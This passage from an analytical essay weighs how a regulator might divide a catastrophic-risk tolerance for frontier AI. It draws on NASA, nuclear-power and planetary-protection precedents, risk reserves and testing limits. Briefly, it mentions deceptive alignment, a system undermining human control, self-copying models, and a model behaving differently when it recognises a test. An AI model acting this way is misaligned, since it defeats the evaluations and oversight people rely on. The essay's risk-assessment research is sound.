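One reason the early estimates were so poor was institutional. *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* argues that NASA found its risk estimates for the Moon programme disturbingly high, stopped making them to avoid public concern, and then designed the Shuttle without them. An organisation that dislikes its estimate of the known risks is unlikely to search hard for others.

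### A multiplier from past mistakes

Other technologies show gaps of a similar size. Benjamin and colleagues found that about 28% of the first five launches of new rockets failed, compared with about 7% of all launches. They also compared nuclear power's record with the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, which put the risk of a core melting at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. By the end of 2012, there had been three such accidents in 15,080 reactor-years, or about 1 in 5,000, four times the predicted rate. In their view, the study had covered only the kind of risk that led to Fukushima, not the causes of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

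Three accidents are not many, but if the study had been right, the chance of at least three in that time would have been only about 4%. A better objection is that the study was about American reactors, and Chernobyl was a Soviet design.

Benjamin and colleagues use these cases to derive rough ratios of a new system's total risk to its known risk. If the total is *K* times the known risk, the known risk can take up at most 1/*K* of the tolerance, and the reserve must be the remaining 1 − 1/*K*.

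| System and organisation | *K*, roughly | Reserve |
|---|---|---|
| At least 125 uses of the same system, with risk that has levelled off | 1 | None |
| Familiar technology, little time pressure, safety ahead of cost and schedule | 2 | 50% |
| New technology, with moderate time pressure, or with more pressure but safety still first | 3 | 67% |
| New technology, significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least as important as safety | 5 | 80% |
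| Technology well beyond past experience, extreme time pressure, safety far behind cost or schedule | Up to 10 | Up to 90% |

The regulator's 40% reserve corresponds to a *K* of about 1.7. That is below the table's recommended value for a new rocket built from familiar parts by a careful organisation under no time pressure. Frontier AI is new technology, and companies develop it in fierce competition, so a *K* of 5 would be easier to defend.

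NASA divides the limit on total risk by the multiplier *K*. If the limit is 0.01 and *K* is 5, the known risks may add up to at most 0.002. The same calculation for AI reduces an overall tolerance of 10 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000 for all the listed pathways, with the other 8 in 100,000 held in reserve. Splitting the 2 in 100,000 into three equal shares gives about 6.7 in a million each, a third of the earlier budgets. Under the cost formula used to compare the ways of splitting the tolerance, this would raise the yearly cost of safety from $26.0 billion to $32.6 billion.

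The change lowers the limit on the yearly probability that an attacker obtains an engineered pathogen from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 30,000. Safeguards for the model that scored 50% on the virology test must now remove about 97% of the risk, up from 90%. The size of the reserve can therefore determine whether a developer may release a model.

### What the multiplier assumes

The first row of the table draws on the records of four launch systems, but each of the other rows relies mainly on one or two. Those systems differed in many ways besides time pressure and management. Benjamin and colleagues also acknowledge that other statistical methods give significantly different early failure rates. They offer the multipliers as an indication of size, not as a prescription.

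The multipliers also apply only if the known risk comes from a full assessment, consistent with the record of similar systems, and not from a partial one that knowingly omits important sources of risk. AI developers have only partial assessments. If a company has modelled only nine cyberattacks, multiplying its estimate by five still gives a figure based only on those attacks.

A rocket's multiplier shrinks with use. In the launch records, the total risk typically halves after about 40 flights, and the handbook assumes that the serious hidden faults have appeared after roughly 125. The multiplier shrinks because engineers keep flying much the same rocket and fix each fault when it appears. AI developers replace the system itself. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 three months later. If a new model can have dangers its predecessor lacked, experience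 with the old one only partly applies, and the multiplier may never shrink.

The faults also come to light through failures. In NASA's example, the permitted total falls from 0.01 on the first flight to 0.001 once the system is mature, so early crews accept ten times the risk of later ones. A test pilot can agree to that, but the public can't agree in the same way to a period of higher risk from AI. Even one catastrophe on the scale the regulator has in mind would also be too many to accept as a way of finding faults.

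### A fixed fraction or a count of surprises

A regulator could avoid these difficulties by fixing the reserve as a fraction of the tolerance, as in the original example. A fixed fraction is simple to enforce, and a company can't argue it down. But it doesn't depend on how good the list is. A company that lists two pathways and a company that has searched hard and found twenty would both hold back 40%, and the careless company would have more of the remaining budget for each pathway.

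Another method starts from an independent estimate of the total. Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, add "unknown causes" to a fault tree as one more input to the OR gate. If *P*ₖ is the probability of failure from known causes and *P*ₜ is the probability from all causes, and the known and unknown causes are independent, the probability from unknown causes is

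*P*ᵤ = (*P*ₜ − *P*ₖ) / (1 − *P*ₖ).

If *P*ₖ is 0.1 and *P*ₜ is 0.3, then *P*ᵤ is about 0.22, and the fault tree accounts for only a third of the total risk. An ordinary risk assessment is the special case in which the analysts know every cause, so *P*ᵤ is zero.

The total has to come from experience with similar systems. Everett and Dezfuli note that the failure rates of launch vehicles have levelled off at around 1 in 200 launches, so it is reasonable to doubt that a new design fails less than once in 500. Analysts can then update both the total and the share of it that the analysis found as evidence comes in. A run of successful flights makes a large unknown cause less likely, although it barely changes the result of a standard risk assessment. For AI, no comparable family of systems provides a starting value for *P*ₜ, so experts who disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe would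 get different reserves.

A regulator could also look at how often new kinds of failure appear. In 1953, the statistician I. J. Good published a formula for a similar problem, crediting the idea to Alan Turing. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If developers report 40 incidents and 8 kinds have occurred only once, the chance that the next incident is of a new kind is about 8/40, or 20%. The regulator might then hold back at least 20% of the tolerance for unlisted pathways.

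This reserve would at least respond to evidence, since it would shrink as incidents began to repeat. But its size depends on how finely investigators sort the incidents. If they treated every incident as unique, the formula would give 100%. The formula also assumes that future incidents come from the same mixture as past ones, which stops being true when a new model can do something the old ones couldn't. And it counts incidents, most of them minor, whereas the reserve is for catastrophes.

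Under all of these methods, it isn't obvious what to do when someone discovers a new pathway. The discovery is evidence that the list was less complete than people thought, which is a reason for a larger reserve. But the natural response is to take the new pathway's budget out of the reserve, which makes it smaller. If the reserve is 4 in 100,000 and the new pathway gets 1 in 100,000, that leaves 3 in 100,000. If a regulator does this every time, its allowance for unlisted pathways will be smallest just after several have been discovered.

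### Looking for the missing pathways

Developers can also try to make the list more complete. Campos and colleagues propose that they start with the risks already described in the literature and leave one out only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model. Developers would have to document their reasons for any omission.

They then recommend open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for new dangers in a model without keeping to categories chosen in advance. Testers from inside and outside the company would need relevant expertise, time and enough access to the model, and the company would have to promise not to suppress what outsiders find. Possible discoveries would go through several rounds of review, and those that turn out to be serious would get more detailed risk modelling.

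Their example is a model that can read very long inputs. A developer may have assumed that a model can help with biological weapons only if it learned the necessary biology in training. But if a user can paste in a large collection of scientific papers, the model can learn the biology while it is in use. A developer that had removed dangerous biology from the training data would have overestimated its protection. As with the Shuttle's foam, the danger, here an engineered pandemic, was already on the list, but its estimated probability was wrong because the estimate left out this route.

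*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more systematic search. Assessors go through the aspects of an AI system, such as its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and what it can act on, and ask what hazards each might create. They then trace the chain of events from the system to possible harms, and also work backwards from those harms. Ziosi and colleagues describe the method as adapted from established practice in nuclear power and aviation.

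A systematic search reduces the chance that assessors overlook a danger because nobody thought of it. But it covers only the aspects on its list, so if the list omits long inputs, the search won't find the problem they cause. Open-ended testers might find that problem by chance, but they can't test how a model will behave once thousands of companies have connected it to tools that don't exist yet.

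Neither search measures what remains undiscovered. A regulator could get some idea of this by having several teams search independently. If the teams find mostly the same pathways, the list probably contains most of what such teams can find. If they find mostly different ones, a large reserve makes sense.

Current practice lags behind these proposals. Ziosi and colleagues consider methods for anticipating misuse of frontier AI immature, partly because what a model can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. They also report that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

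### What companies have added and dropped

Leading companies' safety frameworks give a rough idea of how unsettled the lists are. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, tracked four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI also promised to keep looking for categories nobody had identified yet. The April 2025 version tracked biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats, along with several risks posed by autonomous models, to a list for further research. It dropped persuasion from the framework, saying it would handle that risk through other means, such as its rules for political campaigning.

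Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. In February 2025 the company added deceptive alignment, the danger that a system deliberately undermines human control. In September 2025 it added harmful manipulation, the misuse of a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced that threshold with a checkpoint that leads to further evaluation, and introduced thresholds for AI that can do AI research.

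Within six months, one company removed persuasion from its list and another added manipulation, so they can't both have had a complete list of the same dangers. But these changes are weak evidence about unknown pathways, because the companies were choosing what to track among risks that researchers had already discussed. A regulator that used any one company's list would need part of its reserve for dangers that a competitor had already listed.

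### An arbitrary reserve or none

The obvious objection to a reserve is that its size is arbitrary. Raising it from 40% to 90% cuts the budget for every listed pathway to a sixth, and no measurement can establish which size is right. People could therefore ask for whatever size suits them, such as 90% to stop a technology or 10% to help sell it. NASA partly concedes this. It recommends cost and schedule reserves large enough to give 70% confidence that a project will stay within its limits, but for safety it settles for a best estimate of the unknown risk, because a claim of high confidence would be hard to justify.

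Benjamin and colleagues reply that leaving out the reserve amounts to assuming that the unknown and underappreciated risks are small compared with the known ones. Leaving it out is also a choice to set it at zero, which the records of rockets and reactors make one of the least plausible values. The reply is a convincing argument for having a reserve, but it doesn't help much in deciding the size. A regulator can at least set the figure before any company has a product waiting for approval, publish the reasons, and say in advance what evidence would change it.

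Whatever its size, a reserve doesn't directly reduce the unlisted risks. Holding back 80% of the tolerance makes developers reduce the listed risks, but the unlisted ones could still exceed the reserve. Benjamin and colleagues give a reason to expect some indirect reduction. Many safety measures protect against more than the accident that prompted them, so reducing the known risks often reduces the unknown ones too. After the loss of Columbia, for example, NASA began to inspect the Shuttle in orbit for damage from foam, and the same inspections could find damage from tiny meteoroids. Very specific measures don't have this wider benefit.

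A filter that stops an AI model from answering questions about particular viruses may meet the budget for engineered pandemics but do nothing about a danger nobody has listed. Limits on what an AI agent can access, or the ability to shut a model down quickly everywhere it is running, could help against both. A regulator that wants the stricter budgets to also reduce unlisted risks would therefore have to consider how developers meet those budgets, and give more credit for general protections than for narrow ones.

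## Does the division hold when the risk model may be badly wrong?

A reserve allows for pathways nobody has listed, but the estimates for the listed ones may be wrong too. If every estimate is ten times too low, developers can appear to meet all their budgets, and the budgets can add up to the intended total, while the real risk from those pathways is ten times what the regulator meant to allow. The less accurate the estimates are likely to be, the less a regulator can rely on the division.

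### How errors build up along a pathway

An estimate for a pathway is usually a product of several factors, so an error in any one of them carries through to the result. Suppose there are five factors, each with a 90% chance of lying between a third of the experts' best estimate and three times that estimate. Suppose also that each factor has a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The best estimate is then the median, and is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low.

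On the logarithmic scale, each factor has a standard deviation of ln 3 / 1.645, or 0.67. If the five errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the product is √5 × 0.67, or 1.49. Experts then know the product to within a factor of e^(1.645 × 1.49), or about 12. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the uncertainty is a factor of 3⁵, or about 240. Errors are correlated when they share a cause. For example, experts who underestimate attackers' skill will probably underestimate the probability of every stage of an attack.

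A few very high values pull the mean of a log-normal distribution above its median. If *s* is the standard deviation on the logarithmic scale, the mean is e^(*s*²/2) times the median. The table applies this to a pathway with a median estimate of 1 in 100,000 per year and a budget of twice that.

| | Errors independent | Errors move together |
|---|---|---|
| 90% interval around the median | Factor of 12 either way | Factor of 240 either way |
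| Mean divided by median | About 3 | About 260 |
| Mean yearly probability | 3 in 100,000 | 2.6 in 1,000 |
| Chance that the true value exceeds the budget | 32% | 42% |

If the regulator's rule uses the median, the developer meets its budget in both cases. If the rule uses the mean, the developer exceeds the budget by half in the first case and by a factor of 130 in the second. A regulator that wants to limit the average number of catastrophes should use the mean. The budgets also add up properly only if they are limits on means. If all three pathways in the regulator's example have medians exactly at their budgets of 2 in 100,000, with independent errors, the medians add up to 6 in 100,000. The means add up to 18 in 100,000, nearly twice the overall tolerance of 10 in 100,000, which includes the reserve.

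The mean can depend heavily on the upper end of the curve, about which nobody has evidence. When the errors move together, half of the mean comes from cases in which the yearly probability of catastrophe is above about 70%. A small part of the curve lies above 100%, which is impossible, and capping those values at 100% lowers the mean from 2.6 to 1.7 in 1,000. A company could therefore reduce its estimate considerably by choosing a different shape for the curve, so a regulator that bases its limits on means would also have to say how companies should calculate them.

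Existing AI risk estimates only partly allow for the risk model being wrong. SaferAI's cyberattack models carry the experts' ranges through to the result but treat most of the factors as independent. Anterola and colleagues give single values and leave the ranges for later work. But when they varied two stages of an attack, starting from SaferAI's probabilities for ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, the chance of success ranged from about 5% to 12%.

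### If the reasoning is flawed

These ranges express doubt about the numbers in a model and assume that the model itself is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, drop that assumption. They point out that a calculated probability applies only if the argument behind it is correct. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

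Their example is a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is seriously flawed, and that the chance of catastrophe is also 1 in 1,000 if it is. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

The same calculation causes trouble for a pathway budget. Suppose a developer's risk model puts the yearly probability of an engineered pandemic at 1 in a million, well within the budget of 2 in 100,000. If there is a 1% chance that the reasoning is flawed, and a 1% yearly risk if it is, the flaw alone adds

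0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 10,000.

That is five times the pathway's budget and equal to the regulator's tolerance for all pathways combined. Extra safeguards that lowered the model's own estimate to 1 in a billion would barely change the total unless they also lowered the risk in the cases where the model is wrong.

A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also describe the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, which was expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons but yielded 15. The designers understood the physics, but their model of the bomb left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy. Nobody has a theory of how AI causes harm that is as well tested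 as nuclear physics, so the chance of a serious flaw in an AI risk model is probably well above 1%.

The risk if the reasoning is flawed is harder to estimate. A natural choice is the estimate an informed person would make without the model, but informed people disagree widely. In a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding forecasting record, gave about 2%. In a later project, the institute brought together people worried about AI and sceptics for several weeks of debate. The two groups finished with median estimates of 20% and 0.12%, respectively, for an existential catastrophe by 2100.

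Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the last two estimates come to about 3 in 1,000 per year for the worried group and 2 in 100,000 for the sceptics. A 1% chance of a flaw in the risk model would add about 3 in 100,000 per year for the worried group, which on its own exceeds a pathway budget of 2 in 100,000, but only 2 in 10 million for the sceptics. The formula is correct for both groups, but whether the possible flaw breaks the budget depends mostly on what each group believed about AI before anyone built a risk model.

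### A flawed safety report for a particle collider

The main example in *Probing the Improbable* is the safety of particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory, physicists considered whether it might create "strange matter" that would convert the Earth into more of itself. Because cosmic rays cause similar collisions in space without destroying the stars, one influential analysis put the risk at less than 2 in a billion per year of operation.

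The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the argument. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, they noted, because even if such disasters were common, anyone able to discuss them would be on a planet that had escaped them by luck.

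Tegmark and Bostrom calculated a risk of less than 1 in a trillion per year, which was lower than the original bound, so the correction did not show that the collider was dangerous. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so the chance of a flaw has to be multiplied by the risk of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. For colliders, general knowledge of physics may keep that risk small. AI developers have much less general knowledge of this kind to rely on.

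A flaw in a risk estimate might mean that the true risk is lower, not higher. Ord and colleagues accept this for moderate estimates but reply that it hardly matters for tiny ones, because almost any other value would be higher. Critics might also object that the same argument would give us reason to fear dropping a pencil, since nobody can rule out every way in which that might destroy the world. The reply is that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause the disaster, so the two possibilities balance.

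AI developers can't dismiss the concern as similarly far-fetched. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) observes that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. A small chance of a flawed argument barely changes an estimate as high as 1 in 100. The problem arises when a developer claims that its safeguards have reduced the risk to 1 in a million, which is the kind of claim that a strict budget requires.

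A second argument can help if it doesn't depend on the first. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. If the risk of catastrophe is 1% when both are flawed, this adds only 1 in a million to the overall risk. But if the second argument is flawed half of the time when the first one is, the added risk is 5 in 100,000, which is again over the budget. Two teams that use the same benchmark, consult the same experts and assume the same list of attack stages are likely to produce arguments with correlated flaws.

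### How long would a test have to run?

At the probabilities in question, testing would take too long to replace the argument. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated the testing time for a computer system required to fail with a probability of at most one in a billion on a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this requirement would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies tested at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

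Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what a clean record proves. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then sees it run for a time *t*₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

A system that has run for a thousand hours without a failure has a 50% chance of running for another thousand without one, and the same holds for a billion hours. By this rule, supporting a pathway budget of 2 in 100,000 per year would take about 50,000 years without a catastrophe. Anyone who claims such a low risk after a few years of safe operation is relying almost entirely on what they believed beforehand.

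A developer can test some parts of an AI system much faster than this. If a filter blocks 3 million dangerous requests in a row, the developer can be 95% confident that it lets through fewer than 1 in a million requests of that kind, and a computer can run a test of that size. But Littlewood and Strigini stress that the result applies only to the conditions of the test. Attackers look for requests that the filter handles badly, so the test may be weak evidence of how often the filter will block their requests.

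In a second paper, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini noted that faster computers had made very long tests more feasible, but had shifted the doubt to the test equipment and to whatever decides if each output is correct. When an AI model is tested, another AI model may judge the outputs, and the model under test may behave differently because it recognises the test.

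A developer can't easily get around the limit by combining several safeguards, either. Butler and Finelli consider three separately written programs that run once a second and vote on each result, where each program fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, the system fails with a probability of about 1 in 100 million per hour. If they aren't, the probability could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100. Tests would rarely show whether the failures are independent. Programs could fail together a thousand times more often than independence implies and still show no joint failure in a century of testing. In one experiment they cite, researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independent ones would.

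### The accident record of nuclear power

Nuclear power is one of the few fields with both detailed risk models and enough experience to check them. Benjamin and colleagues found that reactors melted down about four times as often as the 1975 Reactor Safety Study had predicted. They counted Fukushima as one of three accidents, but three reactors melted down there. Counting reactors instead of accidents gives five meltdowns in the same 15,080 reactor-years, or about 1 in 3,000, nearly seven times the predicted 1 in 20,000. One tsunami disabled the cooling of all three Fukushima reactors, and an analysis that treats each reactor separately can easily miss such a shared cause.

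An error of a factor of four to seven is serious but smaller than the factor of 12 in the example with five independent errors. This is fairly good evidence that a careful model can usefully estimate the risk of a rare accident. But the modellers had advantages that AI researchers lack, including designs that stay the same for decades and records of how often valves and pumps fail.

The record can't confirm the lower figures that the industry now aims for. If every reactor had met the US limit on core damage of 1 in 10,000 per year, there would still have been about a 19% chance of three or more accidents, so the record neither confirms nor rules out that reactors met the limit on average. A manufacturer might claim 1 in 100,000 for a new design. The world's roughly 440 reactors would need more than two centuries to run for 100,000 reactor-years, and most of them are older designs.

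### Sharing out the risk of contaminating Mars

Space agencies once divided a small probability much as an AI regulator might. In the 1960s, scientists worried that microbes carried on spacecraft would grow on Mars and ruin the search for life there. The international Committee on Space Research (COSPAR) aimed to keep the total probability of contaminating the planet below about 1 in 1,000 over the whole period of exploration, and this total was shared out among countries and their missions. To show that a mission kept to its share, engineers multiplied the number of microbes on board by the probabilities that a microbe would survive the journey, reach a suitable place and grow.

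The last of these factors was the least certain. Estimates of the chance that a microbe from Earth would grow on Mars changed by several orders of magnitude as scientists learned more about the planet, and each revision changed how thoroughly engineers had to clean a spacecraft. In the 1980s, COSPAR replaced the calculation for most missions with categories based on the destination and type of mission. A typical Mars lander may now carry no more than 300,000 bacterial spores on its surfaces, a number that engineers can estimate from swabs.

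A probability limit of 1 in 10,000 per mission remained in place for Jupiter's moon Europa, which has an ocean under its ice. In 2012, the US National Research Council advised against multiplying factors to estimate such probabilities for icy bodies unless data clearly established each factor's value and variation and showed that the factors were independent. It proposed a series of yes-or-no questions instead, such as whether the destination lacks liquid water. A clear yes to that question would exempt the mission from further measures. A mission that no question exempted would have to meet strict cleaning requirements.

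This is the closest precedent for dividing one total among many actors, and the experts largely abandoned it because the factors were uncertain. AI risk models meet the council's condition no better than the microbe calculation did. But the council still used a probability in one of its yes-or-no questions, which is whether the spacecraft has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching a habitable environment within 1,000 years. Engineers can estimate that chance much better than they can estimate the growth of microbes. The drawback of the yes-or-no approach is that nobody can add up the answers to find the total risk from all missions.

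### Detailed models or direct questions?

If long chains of factors are so fragile, it might be better to ask experts for the final number. In an online exchange with SaferAI about its nine cyberattack models, AI safety researcher Fabien Roger suggested describing a new AI model in full to cybersecurity experts and asking how much yearly damage they expect. He guessed that this would be more accurate than asking how a benchmark score changes the success rates of individual stages of an attack and multiplying the answers.

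Roger's main reason was that the detailed models leave out factors that could each greatly change the answer. If AI makes an attack very profitable, far more criminals will attempt it. If the losses become severe, companies will spend more on defence and governments may intervene. Experts can take this into account when they judge the total, but the models assume that defences stay the same. He thought that nuclear safety relies on models much more than cybersecurity does.

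SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier to reason about, and cited older research in which breaking a question down improved estimates. When experts receive a broad question, they may each imagine a different scenario without realising it. A detailed model also shows which stage of an attack contributes most to the risk, so a company can decide what to fix. SaferAI accepted that its fixed assumptions about attackers and defenders were probably the models' biggest drawback, and that combining the answers might undo the benefit of asking narrow questions.

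SaferAI also said that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. Roger considered this a bad reason to prefer such questions. If experts agree about every stage but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the stages combine, and the organiser's choice of model then hides that disagreement.

Roger is probably right that the structure matters more than the stages, because the total depends so much on whether errors are correlated. But a regulator that divides a tolerance needs some breakdown, because a single number for all cyber damage doesn't show which safeguards would bring it within the tolerance. Direct estimates are also no more reliable than a breakdown when experts have little experience of the outcome, as the gap between estimates of 20% and 0.12% for an existential catastrophe suggests.

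SaferAI would like to use both methods and compare them, but has lacked the time and money. It spent eight weeks and $10,000 estimating one scenario with human experts. The comparison would be worth much more than that to a regulator. If the detailed model gave a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 and the same experts directly estimated 1 in 1,000, the regulator would know, before relying on the lower number, that either the model or the experts' direct estimate had left something out.

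### What a wrong number is still good for

A risk model can be useful even if its totals are inaccurate, partly because outsiders can check explicit numbers. If a company says that its vetting excludes 99% of criminals, an auditor can test this by sending in applicants with false identities. A critic would have nothing specific to dispute if the company said only that its risk was "moderate". Such an audit can correct a wrong number, but it is less likely to find a stage that the company left out of the model.

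A model can also rank dangers correctly even when it gets their levels wrong. If an analyst makes the same mistake about every pathway, such as assuming that all attackers are half as common as they are, the mistake cancels when the analyst compares pathways. Independent mistakes don't cancel in this way. Suppose experts know the risk of each of two pathways to within a factor of 12, with independent errors. If the first pathway's estimated risk is three times the second's, there is still a 30% chance that the second is more dangerous. If it is thirty times the second's, the chance falls to about 5%. A regulator can therefore use rankings for decisions that depend on large differences in risk, but shouldn't use them to choose between budgets of 2 and 3 in 100,000.

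The ranking can also change as AI improves. In SaferAI's model of ransomware attacks on small companies, attackers without AI found it harder to gain extra privileges on a computer than to move from one computer to another. With the AI systems of late 2025, the order reversed. A company that had planned its defences around the first ranking would have strengthened the wrong stage.

The 1975 Reactor Safety Study is the usual example of a risk model that was useful even though its probability estimates were unreliable. American regulators had previously concentrated on very large accidents, such as the sudden break of a main pipe. The study found that apparently minor events, including small leaks and operator mistakes, contributed more to the risk. In 1978, a review group concluded that it couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, and that the study had greatly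 understated its own uncertainty. The NRC partly rejected the findings in January 1979. Two months later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, the operators misunderstood what was happening and reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

The study had therefore identified a neglected type of danger before an accident demonstrated it. It was weaker on how operators might make a small leak worse, which may be why Benjamin and colleagues say that it didn't cover the causes of Three Mile Island. The example also shows that a correct warning is of little use if nobody acts on it. Arguments about the totals may have distracted people from this warning.

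These benefits justify building and publishing risk models, but not treating a calculated risk of 1 in 100,000 as proof that a developer has met a budget of 2 in 100,000.

### Safety margins

The simplest remedy is to require estimates well below the budget. With five independent errors of a factor of 3, a developer that wants 95% confidence of meeting a budget of 2 in 100,000 needs a median estimate about 12 times below the budget, or 1.7 in a million. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the median estimate has to be about 240 times below it, or 8 in 100 million. The margin therefore has to depend on how the errors are correlated, which is one of the things people know least about.

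Margins also work less well for software than for bridges. An engineer who makes a beam twice as strong as necessary can expect it to survive loads somewhat heavier than planned, because stress increases predictably with load. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually has no equivalent of stress, and fails on particular combinations of inputs that may look ordinary. A language model that refuses 1,000 obviously dangerous requests may still answer one that is worded unusually.

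A numerical margin doesn't help against flawed reasoning either. In the earlier example, the possible flaw adds 1 in 10,000 however low the developer's own estimate is. The regulator can reduce that added risk only by making a flaw less likely or less harmful. To make flaws less likely, Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculation, and having one team try to show that a danger is real while another assesses it neutrally. They also suggest checking a model's predictions about smaller, more common disasters. For AI, this could mean comparing predicted and actual losses from ransomware, although a model that predicts those losses well could still be wrong about a pandemic.

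### Coarse bands

A regulator could also put each pathway into a risk band, such as between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 per year, instead of asking for precise numbers. Britain's National Risk Register similarly places very different dangers in broad categories of likelihood and impact, as Touzet and colleagues describe. Bands discourage arguments over whether a risk is 1.9 or 2.1 in 100,000, a difference nobody could detect.

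But even a tenfold band is narrow compared with the likely errors. If an estimate is in the middle of the band and is uncertain by a factor of 12 either way, the true value has about a 56% chance of being inside the band. If the factor is 240, the chance is 27%. Bands are also awkward to add. Three pathways, each with a risk between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, have a total risk between 3 and 30 in 100,000, so the regulator can't tell whether they meet an overall tolerance of 10 in 100,000. Wider bands better reflect what people know, but they can make the division too vague to enforce.

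### Fixed engineering rules

Fixed requirements, which apply whatever the calculated probability, avoid some of these problems. Touzet and colleagues studied nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine probability estimates with fixed requirements. Aviation, for example, bans designs in which a single failure would be catastrophic, which protects passengers even if an engineer's estimate of a part's failure probability is a thousand times too low.

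Touzet and colleagues want the same combination for AI but say that today's models make it difficult, because developers can't inspect a trained network and prove that it will never do a particular thing. They call for research into AI systems whose safety people can verify. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, so if the description leaves something out, the system can fail even though the proof is correct.

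Some useful rules don't depend on knowing how an AI model works internally. A regulator could require developers to put at least two safeguards between a user and instructions for making a pathogen, to test hacking agents only on networks with no outside connection, and to be able to shut a model down everywhere within minutes. People can still apply such rules badly, as Anthropic's misconfigured tests showed in 2026, but an inspector can check a network connection much more easily than a probability of 1 in 100,000.

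Fixed rules don't measure how much risk remains. A developer with a dangerous enough model could obey all of them and still be far above the overall tolerance. Deciding which rules are worth the burden they impose also still requires at least a rough estimate of the risk.

### As low as reasonably practicable

The last remedy is to keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth, as British nuclear operators must. This seems to avoid the need for an accurate total, because the developer only has to judge whether the next safeguard is worthwhile. For example, if a cheap measure would remove a large share of the risk, the developer should adopt it under almost any estimate of the total risk.

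Whether an expensive safeguard is worth its cost can depend entirely on the risk model. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and halves the probability of a catastrophe that would kill a million people. If the model estimates that probability at 2 in 100,000 per year, the safeguard prevents 10 expected deaths a year, at $100 million each. US transport regulators value a prevented death at a little over $10 million, so a developer could argue that the safeguard isn't worth the money. But if the true probability is 2 in 1,000, the safeguard prevents 1,000 expected deaths a year, at $1 million each, and the developer could not defend leaving it out.

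Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measuring the reliability of conventional software is important for showing that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. He argues that this measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case. Where it is possible, a company that only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. The "as low as reasonably practicable" principle therefore works best together with estimates, and it requires developers to explain why they have not done more to reduce risk.

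It also needs an upper limit, as in Britain. A regulator could set that limit at a level the evidence can support, even if it is looser than people would like. Littlewood and Strigini describe this option for new systems whose safety nobody can yet demonstrate. Engineers can deploy such systems with limited confidence, not deploy them, or work to a less strict requirement at first. Choosing the less strict requirement would be an open political decision about how much risk to accept, and nobody would have to claim a lower risk than the technical evidence supports.
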